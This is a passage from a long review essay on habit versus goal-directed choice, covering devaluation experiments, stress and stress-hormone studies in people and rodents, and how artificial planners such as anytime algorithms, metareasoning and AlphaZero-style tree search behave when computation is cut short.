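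In rodents, there is evidence for habit beyond this inference. Watson and colleagues describe experiments in which disabling one part of the striatum made habitual animals sensitive to devaluation again, while disabling a neighboring part made goal-directed animals act from habit. If the habitual animals had merely been confused about which food they wanted, disabling part of the brain should not have cleared up the confusion, so something must have been overriding what they knew. Researchers cannot do this to healthy people, so they have relied on training instead, since a test that measures habit should give higher habit scores after more practice.

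### Training that should produce habits

Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009), in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, reported evidence that extended training can produce habits in people. Participants pressed keys at their own pace to earn two snacks, each signaled by its own picture. Sixteen people trained for one day and fifteen for three days. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until it no longer appealed. The one-day group pressed less for that snack afterward, but the three-day group kept pressing.

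Nine years after it was published, the experiment by Tricomi and colleagues was still the only published one to show that extensive training produces habits in people. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit and colleagues calculated that 16 people would be enough to detect an effect as large, but aimed for at least 24 per group to be safe. In one of their five experiments, participants pressed a foot pedal to cancel an electric shock to the wrist, and the experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one side. People who had practiced 33 times with each signal showed no more habit than people who had practiced twice. Because 33 trials is not much practice, this experiment is weak evidence about habits that take days to form.

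The two experiments that copied the snack task are stronger evidence. The table shows the change in presses per second from the end of training to the test. The last column is the difference between the two changes, which should shrink if training makes people less sensitive to devaluation.

| Replication | Training | Average presses in training | Change, snack still wanted | Change, snack eaten to satiety | Difference |
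|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 64 people | 1 day | 1,897 | +0.42 | −0.24 | 0.66 |
| First, 64 people | 3 days | 8,642 | +0.44 | −0.40 | 0.84 |
| Second, 51 people | 1 day | 2,105 | +0.31 | −1.10 | 1.41 |
| Second, 51 people | 3 days | 11,407 | −0.26 | −1.65 | 1.39 |

Three days of training made no clear difference in either experiment. The data were about four times as likely if training had no effect on sensitivity to devaluation as if it had one. The second group of participants also did a faster test. Each picture stayed on screen for 0.8 seconds, and they had to respond only for the snack they preferred. Over 27 trials with each picture, they pressed about 22 times for the preferred snack and fewer than 3 times for the other, however long they had trained.

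De Wit and colleagues noticed a difference in procedure that might explain the original result. They reminded participants at the start of every training day that they could stop pressing if they wanted no more of a snack. Tricomi and colleagues gave that instruction only on the first day, so their one-day group heard it just before the test and their three-day group heard it two days earlier. The three-day group may have forgotten it. De Wit and colleagues suspect this difference is minor, but it shows how easily forgetting an instruction can be mistaken for habit.

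In *Characterizing habit learning in the human brain*, Gera and colleagues repeated the snack task with 123 people in a brain scanner, as in the original study. They also found no effect of training, so the stress of lying in a scanner probably does not explain why the original result failed to reappear.

The snack task may also be poorly suited to studying habits. Watson and colleagues note that rats do not form habits when they learn to earn more than one kind of food with more than one action, and the human task trains two actions for two foods. The model by Keramati and colleagues also predicts that habits will not form when the choice is between two equally good foods, although each picture in the snack task calls for only one key.

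### Did the snack lose its value?

Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression*, ran the snack task in several laboratories. On average, participants adjusted to devaluation whether they had trained for one day or three. But when the researchers sorted participants by how much they had adjusted, only about a third had cut back on the unwanted snack, and the rest pressed about equally for both snacks. Pool and colleagues concluded that the task produces habits within a single day, which leaves little for further training to add. Gera and colleagues found a similar split and drew the same conclusion.

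Vázquez-Millán and colleagues dispute that a habit can reach full strength in one session. They argue that people would then become rigid after very little experience, and habits would no longer be suited to stable settings. They think many of the apparently habitual participants still wanted the snack. Participants don't have to eat what they earn, so someone who is full may keep collecting snacks for later. They cite a study by Hogarth and Chase in which experimenters tried to devalue tobacco by letting smokers smoke their fill. The smokers kept working for cigarettes, knowing they would want to smoke again.

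Vázquez-Millán and colleagues therefore replaced the snacks with gold bars and diamonds, both worth money. After training, they told participants that earning gold would from now on reduce their pay. They analyzed 107 students, 55 who had trained for one day and 52 who had trained for three. Each student's score was

(presses for diamonds after − before) − (presses for gold after − before)

A score near zero means that the student treated the two outcomes alike, and a high score means that the student cut back specifically on gold. The same sorting method now put 71 of the 107 students in the group that clearly adjusted. Most of the other 36 also cut back, but by less. Students who trained longer were more flexible, with 77% of the three-day group clearly adjusting, compared with 56% of the one-day group. If the task had made people's behavior fully habitual on the first day, better devaluation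 should not have made so many of them flexible.

The researchers also found that the score can make people who press slowly look habitual. Someone who pressed three times a second for each outcome and then stopped pressing for gold scores 3, but someone who did the same at 0.2 presses a second scores 0.2. Some of the students whom the method classed as insensitive to devaluation had never pressed for gold in the test.

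Weak devaluation probably does not explain all of the earlier results. Students who rated gold as less attractive than diamonds adjusted more, with a correlation of 0.32. When Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalyzed the snack data, the correlations were 0.20 for Pool's participants and 0.28 for Gera's. These correlations explain only 4% to 10% of the variation in how people ranked on adjustment, although one or two ratings per person are a crude measure and may understate the link. The study also had no comparison group that ate snacks, so the change from food to money, or the bluntness of the instruction, may have made people more deliberate. Still, the study shows that failure to adjust is poor evidence of habit unless researchers have checked that each person no longer wanted the reward.

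### Does the two-step task measure what it seems to?

The two-step task needs no devaluation, because researchers estimate planning and cached values from the same stream of choices. Kool and colleagues simulated players whose weight on planning ran from 0 to 1, over a wide range of learning rates and levels of randomness, and found that more planning did not increase earnings. One reason is that the first choice matters little. Suppose the best option under pink wins 60% of the time and the best under blue wins 50%. A player who picks left, which usually leads to pink, wins with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57, and a player who picks right wins with probability 0.53. Even perfect planning would then gain only four percentage points over always making the worse first choice.

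Kool and colleagues think the task can still serve as a measure, because planners and model-free players respond differently to rare transitions, whatever they earn. But someone who earns nothing extra by planning has little reason to do it, so the task may measure willingness to plan more than ability. When the same researchers redesigned the task so that planning earned more reward, people planned more than they did in the original.

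Feher da Silva and Hare raised a deeper objection in 2020, arguing that people who plan with a mistaken model of the task can look partly model-free. One such mistake would be enough to produce the whole model-free pattern. Suppose a participant believes that a surprising transition means the links between symbols and colors have swapped. The participant picks left, lands on blue and wins, which raises blue from 0.5 to 0.75 while pink stays at 0.5. Believing that left now usually leads to blue, the participant calculates

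left = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

right = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

and picks left again. If the trial had brought no win, blue would have fallen to 0.25, and the same calculation would favor right. After common transitions, this participant chooses as any planner would. In all four cases the choices match those of someone who uses cached values, although the participant planned every time. Feher da Silva and Hare reported that fuller instructions made people choose mainly by planning, and that many participants misunderstood the task. Some of the 61% weight on cached values that Daw and colleagues found may therefore reflect misunderstanding.

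There are two good replies. First, a fixed misunderstanding cannot explain why people in Otto and colleagues' study planned less on trials with a second task than on trials without one. They might have switched to a cruder model under load, however, so this reply defends the finding that load changes how people choose, but not the claim that they fall back on cached values. Second, the spaceship experiments by Kool, Gershman and Cushman and by Held and colleagues used versions of the task with no rare transitions to misread, and the average weight on planning was still below 1.

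Repeated choices can be misleading in those versions too. In a related task by Doll and colleagues, two starting screens lead to the same pair of second-stage states, and a purely model-free player was expected to learn about each screen separately. But when Kool and colleagues simulated such a player, after a reward reached from one screen it more often chose the same state from the other. This happened because a reward usually means that a good option is available, and the player had often already learned about that option from both screens. Researchers therefore need to fit a full model to the choices instead of relying on how often people repeat them.

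### Looking for the habit itself

If healthy people can usually overrule a habit when they have time, a test without a deadline will miss the habit even if the devaluation worked perfectly. Several researchers have therefore looked for signs of the trained response in people who know what they want.

One sign of a habit is how long people take to act correctly. *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching* treats the extra time needed to override a habit as a sign of conflict between a habit system and a goal-directed system. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe an experiment by Martínez-López and colleagues in which heavily trained people adjusted to new rules but took longer to respond correctly than lightly trained people. Luque and colleagues measured slowing under time pressure as the difference between devalued and still-valued trials, so general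 slowness would cancel out. Confusion is a poor explanation for slow but correct responses, because confused people should make mistakes.

Remapping also helps distinguish habit from guessing, because people who act from habit press a particular old key while people who guess spread their errors. Oh and Collins (2025), in *Computational insights from a novel habit induction protocol*, used remapping without forcing anyone to hurry. Students steered a figure through a maze by choosing among six keys, and practiced either 200 or 600 times. The figure then changed color to signal a second set of rules, which swapped the correct keys for two arms of the maze. In the test, trials under the old and new rules were mixed unpredictably. The color appeared only at the start of each trial, so students had to remember which rules applied. At each arm, they had three seconds to press as many keys as they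 liked.

The habit index compares slips in the two directions:

(new-rule slips − half the random errors) − (old-rule slips − half the random errors)

A new-rule slip means pressing the old key under the new rules, and an old-rule slip means pressing the new key under the old rules. If a student makes 30% slips and 10% random errors under the new rules, and 12% slips and 8% random errors under the old ones, subtracting half the random errors from the slips gives 0.25 and 0.08. The index is the difference, 0.17. For responses between half a second and one second, the 600-trial group scored 0.17 higher than the 200-trial group. By the last half second, the difference was about 0.02. The habitual response appeared early and gave way to the correct one, as it does when experimenters impose a deadline.

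Most of the early difference came from heavily trained students following the old rules more reliably when those rules applied. Their extra slips under the new rules, which are what people usually mean by habit, were not statistically reliable. Oh and Collins excluded about half of their participants, often for failing to learn the second rules or for pressing keys indiscriminately. A fuller report, *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, describes a version that lightly penalized wrong keys, which had about 30% exclusions but a slightly less reliable effect of training. Nobody has yet checked whether scores on this task agree with other measures of habit.

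Training has produced habits in a devaluation test outside the laboratory. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* used a game on participants' own phones and found that people who trained longer were less sensitive to devaluation. But people who used the app more eagerly tended to remain goal-directed, even though they got more practice and more rewards. An exploratory analysis also linked model-free learning to goal-directed behavior rather than habit, and found that planning was linked to neither. These exploratory results need to be replicated, but they fit a proposal by Miller and colleagues, described by Watson and colleagues, that model-free learning and planning both serve goals, while habits form through repetition alone.

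Researchers also disagree about what counts as evidence of habit. *Action-sequence learning, habits and automaticity in obsessive-compulsive disorder* had patients and healthy volunteers practice finger sequences on a phone for a month, and treated fast, fixed, unified performance as a sign of habit. A reviewer objected that this describes skill, since people can perform a practiced sequence on purpose. The researchers replied that requiring habits to be insensitive to goals rules out by definition that habits can serve goals. Both points are reasonable, but speed alone cannot show whether pressure makes people act against what they now want. A pianist, for example, can play fast, fixed sequences and still stop when asked. Testing the effect of pressure requires a measure that detects the old response interfering with a current goal, such as slowing or remapping slips.

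### What remains of the findings on load, deadlines and stress

The finding that a second task weakens planning is fairly well supported, because researchers compared the same people with and without the load. The claim that load strengthens habit is less well supported. Van Timmeren and colleagues found extra slips under load, and these probably did not come from forgetting which outcomes had changed, because people who forgot should also have missed more presses for newly valuable outcomes. But they applied the load after training. In *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress*, neither distraction during training nor five times as many trials increased habit in a devaluation test, although the distraction may have been too easy.

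Remapping slips, in which people give a previously learned response after the correct one has changed, are the best-supported effect of deadlines because testing for them does not require making a reward unwanted. The evidence from the three-stage task that Keramati and colleagues used is more open to doubt because the task relies on rare transitions and compares different people. The students under time pressure may have understood the task's structure less well than the others.

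Schwabe and Wolf's stress result is the most open to doubt, because students rated the drinks after eating but before the ice water, so the ratings cannot show whether stress then changed what they wanted. In the taste-aversion study by Buabang and colleagues, both stressed and unstressed participants rejected the devalued food. Pool and colleagues had found that people who reported more chronic worry and discontent adjusted less to devaluation, but Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found no such link in their participants. The null result of Zwosta and colleagues is much less open to that doubt, because it did not depend on participants losing interest in a reward.

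A remapping test with controlled preparation times would be more informative about stress, because it can separate a stronger habit from weaker control. In the earlier made-up example, the chance of a slip was 71% with 400 milliseconds to prepare and 16% with 600. If stress strengthened the habit by making the old response ready 50 milliseconds sooner, the chances would be 82% and 16%. If it instead weakened control by delaying the correct response by 100 milliseconds, they would be 82% and 50%, so only the results at 600 milliseconds would distinguish the two explanations.

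## Is the shift under stress a sensible adjustment or an impairment?

In some experiments, stressed people planned less or kept working for a drink they no longer wanted. Stress may have adapted how they made decisions to suit a dangerous situation, impaired their ability to plan, or changed what they wanted, for example by making them seek relief. In an emergency, people who had adapted would plan again if a mistake became serious enough, people with an impairment couldn't, and people who wanted relief would keep seeking it.

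### Three explanations of one choice

In Schwabe and Wolf's experiment, a student who has eaten all the pudding she wants and has just held a hand in ice water may still click the symbol for chocolate milk.

On the adjustment view, danger makes each second more valuable, so by the opportunity-cost rule of Keramati and colleagues a decision-maker should act on cached values even though they are sometimes wrong. Stress is a useful cue for this because it comes on automatically, while working out how dangerous a situation is would use up the time that acting quickly could save. In *Preventing the Stress-Induced Shift from Goal-Directed to Habit Action*, Schwabe, Höffken and colleagues (2011) allow that the shift may generally be adaptive because it keeps behavior efficient under stress, but add that it may also contribute to addiction.

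On the impairment view, a stressed person would plan if she could, but stress hormones disrupt the prefrontal cortex, which planning depends on, whatever is at stake. This would explain why the shift appears in a laboratory where nobody is in danger and a quick choice earns nothing. Schwabe, Tegenthoff and colleagues (2012) take this view in *Simultaneous Glucocorticoid and Noradrenergic Activity Disrupts the Neural Basis of Goal-Directed Action* and expect the resulting behavior to make it harder for people to adapt when circumstances change.

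Moors, Buabang and colleagues doubt that the student is ignoring consequences at all. *The role of goal-directed processes in the causation of seemingly habitual behavior*, a doctoral project on their account, contrasts it with the usual one, in which a triggered response is the default and planning corrects it when conditions allow. Moors and colleagues argue that goal-directed processes can also be automatic, run alongside habits and often determine what people do. Researchers may miss this because they track only one of the several outcomes people weigh. The student may have had enough chocolate but still find something sweet comforting, much as people go on eating after a bad day when they are no longer hungry. The account also allows that people can make mistakes in pursuing a goal, or be unable to finish working out what to do under poor conditions, so it overlaps with the impairment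 view.

### Reproducing the shift with pills

Under stress, the body releases both cortisol and noradrenaline, a chemical messenger that raises arousal. In *Concurrent Glucocorticoid and Noradrenergic Activity Shifts Instrumental Behavior*, Schwabe, Tegenthoff and colleagues (2010) tested whether these two chemicals could produce the shift without a stressor. They gave each of 67 people a placebo, 20 mg of hydrocortisone (cortisol as a medicine), 20 mg of yohimbine (a drug that raises noradrenaline activity), or both drugs. Forty-five minutes later, participants began the drink task from the stress experiments, with the same devaluation by eating.

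People who had taken a placebo or only one of the drugs then chose the symbol for the unwanted drink less often than the symbol for the wanted one. The 19 people who had taken both drugs chose the two symbols about equally often. Their ratings of the unwanted drink had dropped like everyone else's, and they remembered as well as the others did which symbol had produced it.

The 2011 study tested whether blocking noradrenaline would prevent the shift. Seventy people took a placebo or 40 mg of propranolol, a beta blocker that prevents some of noradrenaline's effects. About 40 minutes later they put a hand in ice water or warm water, then did the drink task. After a placebo, the stressed group chose the two symbols equally often. After propranolol, the stressed group favored the wanted drink, as unstressed people did, although the ice water raised their cortisol just as much. Schwabe and colleagues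 also report that people with higher cortisol chose the unwanted drink more after a placebo (correlation 0.42) but not reliably after propranolol (0.17). With about 35 people in each group, a difference that large between correlations often arises by chance.

The 2012 study repeated the 2010 drug doses with 69 people in a brain scanner, and the combination of drugs again removed the effect of devaluation. In people who had taken both drugs, the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, responded less to the change in a drink's value. The drugs did not affect areas that earlier studies had linked to habit. Schwabe and colleagues conclude that stress hormones weaken planning rather than strengthen habit, at least after moderate training.

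The evidence that habit was unaffected is weak, because participants had only 50 training trials of each kind. The researchers found no brain area that reliably responded to both the wanted and the unwanted drink during the test, so there was little sign of habit for the drugs to strengthen. Brain activity also did not predict how often participants chose the unwanted drink. The space-trading experiment, by contrast, showed signs of a stronger trained response under stress.

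The three behavioral results agree, but each is statistically fragile. The table gives p-values for the key prediction that the drugs, or stress and propranolol, would change choices in combination, calculated from the test statistics in the three studies. Researchers usually count a value below 0.05 as significant.

| Study | People per group | Whole test | Change from end of training to start of test |
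|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, hydrocortisone and yohimbine | 15 to 19 | 0.053 | 0.043 |
| 2011, propranolol and ice water | 17 or 18 | 0.054 | 0.009 |
| 2012, hydrocortisone and yohimbine in a scanner | 16 to 19 | 0.019 | 0.052 |

Each study passes the threshold on one analysis and just misses it on the other. All three came from the same laboratory. After the 2010 study, the laboratory changed its rule for excluding people who disliked a drink.

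*(Lack of) Effects of noradrenergic stimulation on human working memory performance* reports that yohimbine alone did not impair working memory, which fits the claim that noradrenaline is harmful only in combination with cortisol. But researchers disagree about which chemical matters. *Examining the effect of stress on the flexible updating of avoidance responses* found no link between cortisol and how well people updated what they had learned about a threat, and it suggests that noradrenaline impairs this updating after stress.

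### Why a chemical cause does not decide the matter

These three results fit both a sensible adjustment and an impairment, because either would need a physical mechanism. Fever, for example, has a chemical cause and also helps the body fight infection. If cortisol and noradrenaline together act as a signal that makes the brain value each second more, pills that raise both would set off the signal without any danger, and propranolol would block it despite the stress of the ice water. The orbitofrontal cortex would respond less to changes in value because people were planning less. Hormones that simply disrupt the prefrontal cortex would produce the same results.

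The two views can also both be true. Stress could impair a person's planning while arbitration still works well. Relying on cached values would then be the better choice, as the uncertainty theory predicts, because planning has become unreliable.

The drug studies are more useful for testing whether people saved time or sought relief. In the 2010 study, the drugs did not make people respond faster, and the experimenters fixed the pace of the task, so hurrying would not have earned more drinks. People who had taken both drugs therefore lost the benefit of planning and saved no measurable time. This counts against the idea that they were adjusting well to the task. Someone who sees the shift as a sensible adjustment could reply that the drugs set off a response to danger in a safe laboratory, and that the same response would help in real danger.

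The drugs also did not change people's mood in the 2012 study, which makes it less likely that they wanted comfort, although Schwabe and colleagues note that their questionnaire did not specifically measure stress or anxiety. In the propranolol study, people found the ice water just as unpleasant whichever pill they had taken, but only those on the placebo kept choosing the unwanted drink. If a wish for relief had caused the shift, propranolol should not have prevented it unless the drug also weakened that wish. The researchers asked about stress right after the ice water, about 70 minutes before the final test, so they don't know how people felt when they chose.

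### Weeks of stress in rats and mice

Dias-Ferreira, Sousa and colleagues (2009), in *Chronic Stress Causes Frontostriatal Reorganization and Affects Decision-Making*, found that rats stressed for weeks were less able to choose actions by their consequences, and no longer adjusted in devaluation or contingency degradation tests. The rats' neurons shrank in the medial prefrontal cortex and in the part of the striatum that supports goal-directed action, and grew in the part that supports habit. Bownds (2009), in *Chronic stress dials the brain from adaptive to habitual behaviors*, adds that the rats' behavior returned to normal after four weeks without stress.

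*A dual-pathway architecture for stress to disrupt agency and promote habit* (Giovanniello, Paredes and colleagues, 2025) traced part of the mechanism in mice. The researchers exposed mice to two mild stressors a day for 14 days, such as damp bedding, a tilted cage or brief foot shocks, and began training them a day after the last stressor. Stressed mice learned to press a lever for food as readily as unstressed ones. But after eating their fill of that food, the 22 unstressed mice pressed less for it and the 25 stressed mice did not. A contingency degradation test with 29 other mice gave the same result.

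The researchers then recorded from two pathways that run from the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, to the part of the striatum that supports goal-directed action. In unstressed mice, the pathway from the basolateral amygdala became active when the animal collected food it had earned. In stressed mice, this response was missing, and a pathway from the central amygdala became more active as training went on. When Giovanniello and colleagues silenced the basolateral pathway at each reward during training, unstressed mice later failed the devaluation test. Activating the same pathway in stressed mice during training restored their ability to adjust.

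This is the best evidence for impairment. Neither the training nor the test took place under stress, so the mice had no need to hurry. They had apparently not learned the link between pressing and food that planning requires, and reactivating a single pathway brought that learning back. The result does not rule out adjustment, because an animal might reasonably learn less about the consequences of its actions after two weeks of unpleasant events it could not control. The rats' recovery fits that explanation as well as it fits an injury that heals.

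It is also uncertain how well these results apply to the stress of a few minutes in ice water. The stressed mice failed to learn something, whereas the students in Schwabe and Wolf's 2010 study had finished learning before they were stressed. Schwabe and colleagues also found that the drugs changed brain activity only after devaluation, not during learning.

In *Acute stressor effects on goal-directed action in rats*, Hauber gave rats acute stress after 11 days of training. Eleven rats still avoided the lever for the devalued food after an injection of corticosterone, the rat equivalent of cortisol, with yohimbine (3 mg/kg of each). Rats also still avoided it after a single period of restraint. Only a combination of several restraint stressors removed the effect of devaluation, and only on the second of two test days. Corticosterone levels do not explain the difference well, because the single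 and combined stressors raised them by similar amounts. The 12 rats given the combined stressor also pressed much less overall, which left less room for a difference between the two levers.

Weeks of corticosterone without any other stressor also produce mixed results. In *Chronic corticosterone administration induces negative valence and impairs positive valence behaviors*, treated mice failed a devaluation test but not a contingency degradation test. *Regulation of actions and habits by ventral hippocampal trkB* reports that corticosterone made adolescent mice prone to habit, but not adults. Stress may do more harm when it builds up. Mor (2026) reports that rats become less flexible after repeated restraint, particularly if they then face another mild stressor.

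### Experiments that would separate the views

None of the stress experiments discussed so far varied how much people could gain by planning, how urgent the choice was or how much effort planning took. Zwosta and colleagues, for example, compared gains with avoided losses but kept the amounts fixed. Kool and colleagues varied the reward for planning, but their participants were not under stress.

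An experiment on incentives should raise the stakes only on occasional trials. If the experimenters multiplied every reward by five, each second would also become five times as valuable, and by the opportunity-cost rule people would have no more reason to plan than before. In the earlier made-up example, planning gained 0.12 but took time worth 0.16 once a second was worth 0.08. Suppose stress has raised the value of a second to that level, so the person skips planning. On an occasional trial worth five times as much, planning would gain 0.60, so a person who has adjusted should plan and do as well as someone who is not stressed.

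Suppose instead that stress has damaged planning, so that the person notices only half of the changes that should alter the choice. The gain from planning on the high-stakes trial falls to 0.30, so planning is still worthwhile. But however large the reward, the person will miss the better option on half of the trials where the world has changed. It would therefore be informative to test whether the gap between stressed and unstressed people closes as the stakes rise. If it only narrows, the result would be ambiguous, because extra effort can partly make up for an impairment. Stress may also change how much people value rewards. Zwosta and colleagues cite studies in which stress strengthened the influence of rewards and weakened learning from punishment.

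An experiment could test the role of urgency by penalizing delay in some blocks of trials but not in others. An arbiter that responds to the value of time should stop relying on cached values when delay is not penalized, even under stress, but an impairment should persist. In the closest experiment, *The effects of hydrocortisone and yohimbine on human behavior in approach-avoidance conflicts*, 96 people took the same drug doses as in Schwabe's studies, or a placebo, before playing a game about gathering food under threat from a predator. The drugs did not have the expected effects on behavior, but the game measured how people balance reward against threat and did not separate planning from cached values.

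Experimenters could make planning almost effortless by showing a picture of the drink beside each symbol. The space-trading experiment came close to this when people chose directly between pictures, and stressed people still avoided the worthless one. They knew its value but had trouble using that knowledge to choose an action. Adjustment and impairment can both explain this. A wish for relief explains it less well, unless making trades was comforting in itself.

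To test the changed-goals account, researchers need to name the other goal in advance, because almost any choice serves some goal. They could let stressed people recover in pleasant company before the test, or add an action that brings relief.

| Change made while people are stressed | Adjustment | Impairment | Wish for relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much higher stakes on occasional trials | Gap with unstressed people closes | Gap remains | Gap closes if the reward outweighs relief |
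| Delay costs nothing | Shift disappears | Shift remains | Shift remains |
| Screen shows what each action brings | Shift disappears | Shift shrinks or disappears | Shift remains |
| Another action brings relief | Old response continues | Old response continues | People switch to the new action |

### How much is there to explain?

These tests require a shift that appears reliably, and acute stress has not reliably produced one in people. In the two replications by Smeets and colleagues, even unstressed people did not adjust to devaluation. The three drug studies make that failure harder to explain, because every group that Schwabe's team expected to adjust did so on average, 152 people in total. The original control groups are therefore less likely to have adjusted by chance. The difference may come from the procedure in Schwabe's laboratory, its participants or its rules for excluding them,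 but nobody has identified the cause.

The evidence is weak, and it constrains each view differently. If a few minutes of stress reliably made people value time more, the shift should appear in many tasks, and the null result of Zwosta and colleagues counts against that. Ice water might not be dangerous enough to have this effect, but then the laboratory experiments that use it don't support the adjustment view either. A general impairment of the prefrontal cortex should reduce planning in most people, and the experiments with two-step tasks did not find an effect that broad. The changed-goals account conflicts least with the null results, because it makes no firm prediction about these tasks until someone specifies what stressed people want.

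Chronic stress in mice is a better place to start, because in two tests unstressed mice adjusted and stressed mice did not. Researchers could train stressed mice with a much more valuable food and see whether they learn what the lever produces. If they learned this, the missing response in the basolateral pathway would look more like a threshold that a large enough reward can cross, and less like damage.

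## What does an artificial planner do when its search is cut short?

An engineer can set how much computation a program uses and then run the same problem again with half as much, whereas nobody can measure exactly how much planning a stressed person has lost. Engineers also decide what the program does when it reaches its limit, and computer scientists have studied that decision since at least the 1980s.

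### Algorithms that can stop at any moment

Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, imagined a robot beside a conveyor belt. Someone behind a partition puts objects on the belt at irregular intervals, and the robot has to classify each one after it comes into view and before it reaches the end. A longer analysis makes a correct answer more likely, but the time available varies. A classifier that always takes five seconds has no answer when an object is only three seconds from the end, and it can't use extra time to improve its answer.

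Dean and Boddy proposed anytime algorithms, which a system can interrupt at any moment for the best answer so far. A system should be able to pause and resume such an algorithm with almost no overhead, and the answers should improve predictably with time. A performance profile plots the quality of the answer against computing time. Some profiles are a single step, because the procedure gives no useful answer until it finishes. Others rise quickly and then flatten, as each extra second improves the answer less.

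Performance profiles help a system divide its time between decisions. When returns diminish, Dean and Boddy's rule gives each slice of time to the decision that would gain most from it. Suppose two objects are three seconds from the end of the belt. Successive seconds of analysis add 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05 to the expected reward for the first object, and 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05 for the second. The rule gives one second to the first object and two to the second, for a total of 0.65, whereas three seconds on the first object would add only 0.45. If each classification took two seconds and gave no result before then, the robot could classify only one object.

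*Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys the harder problem of controlling a system built from several anytime algorithms. For example, a robot might use one to interpret camera images and another to plan a route. Spending longer on the images gives the planner better information but leaves less time to plan.

These methods are simplest when extra computation never makes an answer worse. Dean and Boddy pointed out that it can, because the world may change while a robot computes and make its observations obsolete. A program that faces this risk needs a way to decide when to stop.

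### When is another computation worth its cost?

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated each computation as an action with a cost and a benefit, an approach called rational metareasoning. In simplified form,

value of a computation = expected value of the best action after it − value of the best action now − cost of the computation

*Learning to select computations* (2017) treats choosing what to compute, and when to stop, as a decision problem. The states are the program's current beliefs, and the actions are the available computations plus one that ends deliberation. The program should stop and act when no computation has a positive value. Keramati and colleagues' opportunity-cost rule applies the same idea to people.

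Programs often estimate these values with the single-step assumption, a shortcut that values each computation as if the program would act immediately afterward. Suppose one move is known to be worth 0.50 and another has an estimated value of 0.40. Each simulation of the second move carries a penalty of 0.005 and is equally likely to raise or lower its estimate by 0.08. One simulation can lift the estimate only to 0.48, which would not change the choice, so under the single-step assumption the program stops. But there is a one-in-four chance that two simulations would both raise the estimate, bringing it to 0.56. The expected gain is 0.25 × 0.06 = 0.015, more than the combined penalty of 0.010.

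Russell and Wefald (1989) concluded in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* that the single-step assumption does not hold in general. Their Othello program still easily beat alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips branches that cannot affect the result. Both programs evaluated positions in the same way, but Russell and Wefald's program examined far fewer.

*Metareasoning for Concurrent Planning and Execution* applies metareasoning to robots that keep planning while they act, since a robot that people are waiting for cannot stand still until it has a perfect plan. In all these designs, the program ends its own search when more computation isn't worthwhile. If a deadline or an outside limit ends the search first, the program needs a fallback.

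### Four fallbacks

| Fallback | What the program needs beforehand | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Best partial plan | A search that keeps its best result so far | Trouble lies beyond the part it searched |
| Last finished plan | A plan made earlier | The world has changed since then |
| Trained policy | A learned rule that links situations to actions | The situation is unlike the training |
| Safe stop | An action that does no harm when the program has no plan | Stopping is itself dangerous or costly |

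A partial plan usually depends on a stored estimate of what comes after it, as in plan-until-habit. If the program has no such estimate, it can choose moves that lead to a trap just beyond the steps it has searched. In one experiment, a language model wrote a program to play Snake, a game in which a snake grows as it eats and dies if it hits a wall or itself. The program looked five moves ahead, so it could not detect collisions or food beyond that point.

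Safe stops are common in safety-critical control. Engineers may pair a complex controller with a simple, thoroughly checked one that takes over when the complex one is late or gives an unacceptable command. In automated driving, the aim is to reach a "minimal risk condition", such as a stop at the side of the road. One way to guarantee this is to make every plan end in a stop. If the next plan doesn't arrive in time, the car follows the previous one until it stops.

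Whether stopping is safe depends on where it happens. A car can safely stop on the shoulder but not on a railway crossing, and an airplane cannot stop in midair. The designer has to know in advance which action does the least harm, and in some situations every option is bad.

### A tree search that never gets past its prior

In programs like AlphaZero, which plays chess, shogi and Go, a trained policy affects the choice even while the search is running. A neural network ranks the possible moves before any search, and this ranking is the policy prior. The program then runs simulations, each of which explores the move with the highest score. Leaving out a scaling constant, the score is

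Q + P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the move's average result so far, P is its prior, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the number of visits to the current position. The second term is larger for moves with a high prior and for moves the search has rarely tried.

Suppose there are two moves. The prior gives 0.8 to a move whose true value is 0.4 and 0.2 to a move whose true value is 0.6, so it favors the worse one. To keep the arithmetic simple, each simulation returns a move's exact value, Q is 0 for an untried move, and the position starts with one visit.

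| Simulation | Score of the worse move | Score of the better move | Move explored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | Worse |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.28 | Worse |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.45 | Worse |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.63 | Worse |
| 11 | 0.64 | 0.66 | Better |

The first ten simulations all go to the worse move. If the budget is ten or fewer, the program plays that move, as it would have with no search.

With a budget of eleven or more simulations, the result also depends on how the program chooses a move after searching. If it plays the move with the best average result, it chooses correctly from the eleventh simulation onward. If it plays the move it has explored most often, the better move doesn't take the lead until the 35th. After 20 simulations, it has explored the worse move 11 times and the better one 9 times, so two programs with identical searches but using different rules would play different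 moves.

The budget needed to discover the better move grows quickly as the prior becomes more confident in the wrong one.

| Prior on the worse move | Simulation that first tries the better move |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3rd at the latest |
| 0.80 | 11th |
| 0.90 | 32nd |
| 0.95 | 99th |

If the two priors were swapped, the program would play the better move after a single simulation, and further search would not change its choice. Cutting the search short therefore does no harm when the prior favors the better move, but can do great harm when it strongly favors a worse one.

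A search guided by the value of computation would stop exploring the worse move once its value is established as 0.4, because exploring it again cannot change the choice. Suppose the program assigns the other move a 20% chance of being worth 0.6 and an 80% chance of being worth 0.3. One simulation of that move is then worth 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.04, before subtracting the value of the time it takes. *Selecting Computations* (2012) applies this kind of reasoning to tree search in Go.

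AlphaZero's prior stores the results of past searches, because training moves the network's ranking toward the moves that earlier searches explored most. Daw and colleagues suggested that human planning might train cached values in a similar way. But the prior is still a stored ranking, and it may be badly wrong for positions unlike those in training.

### Language models playing against a clock

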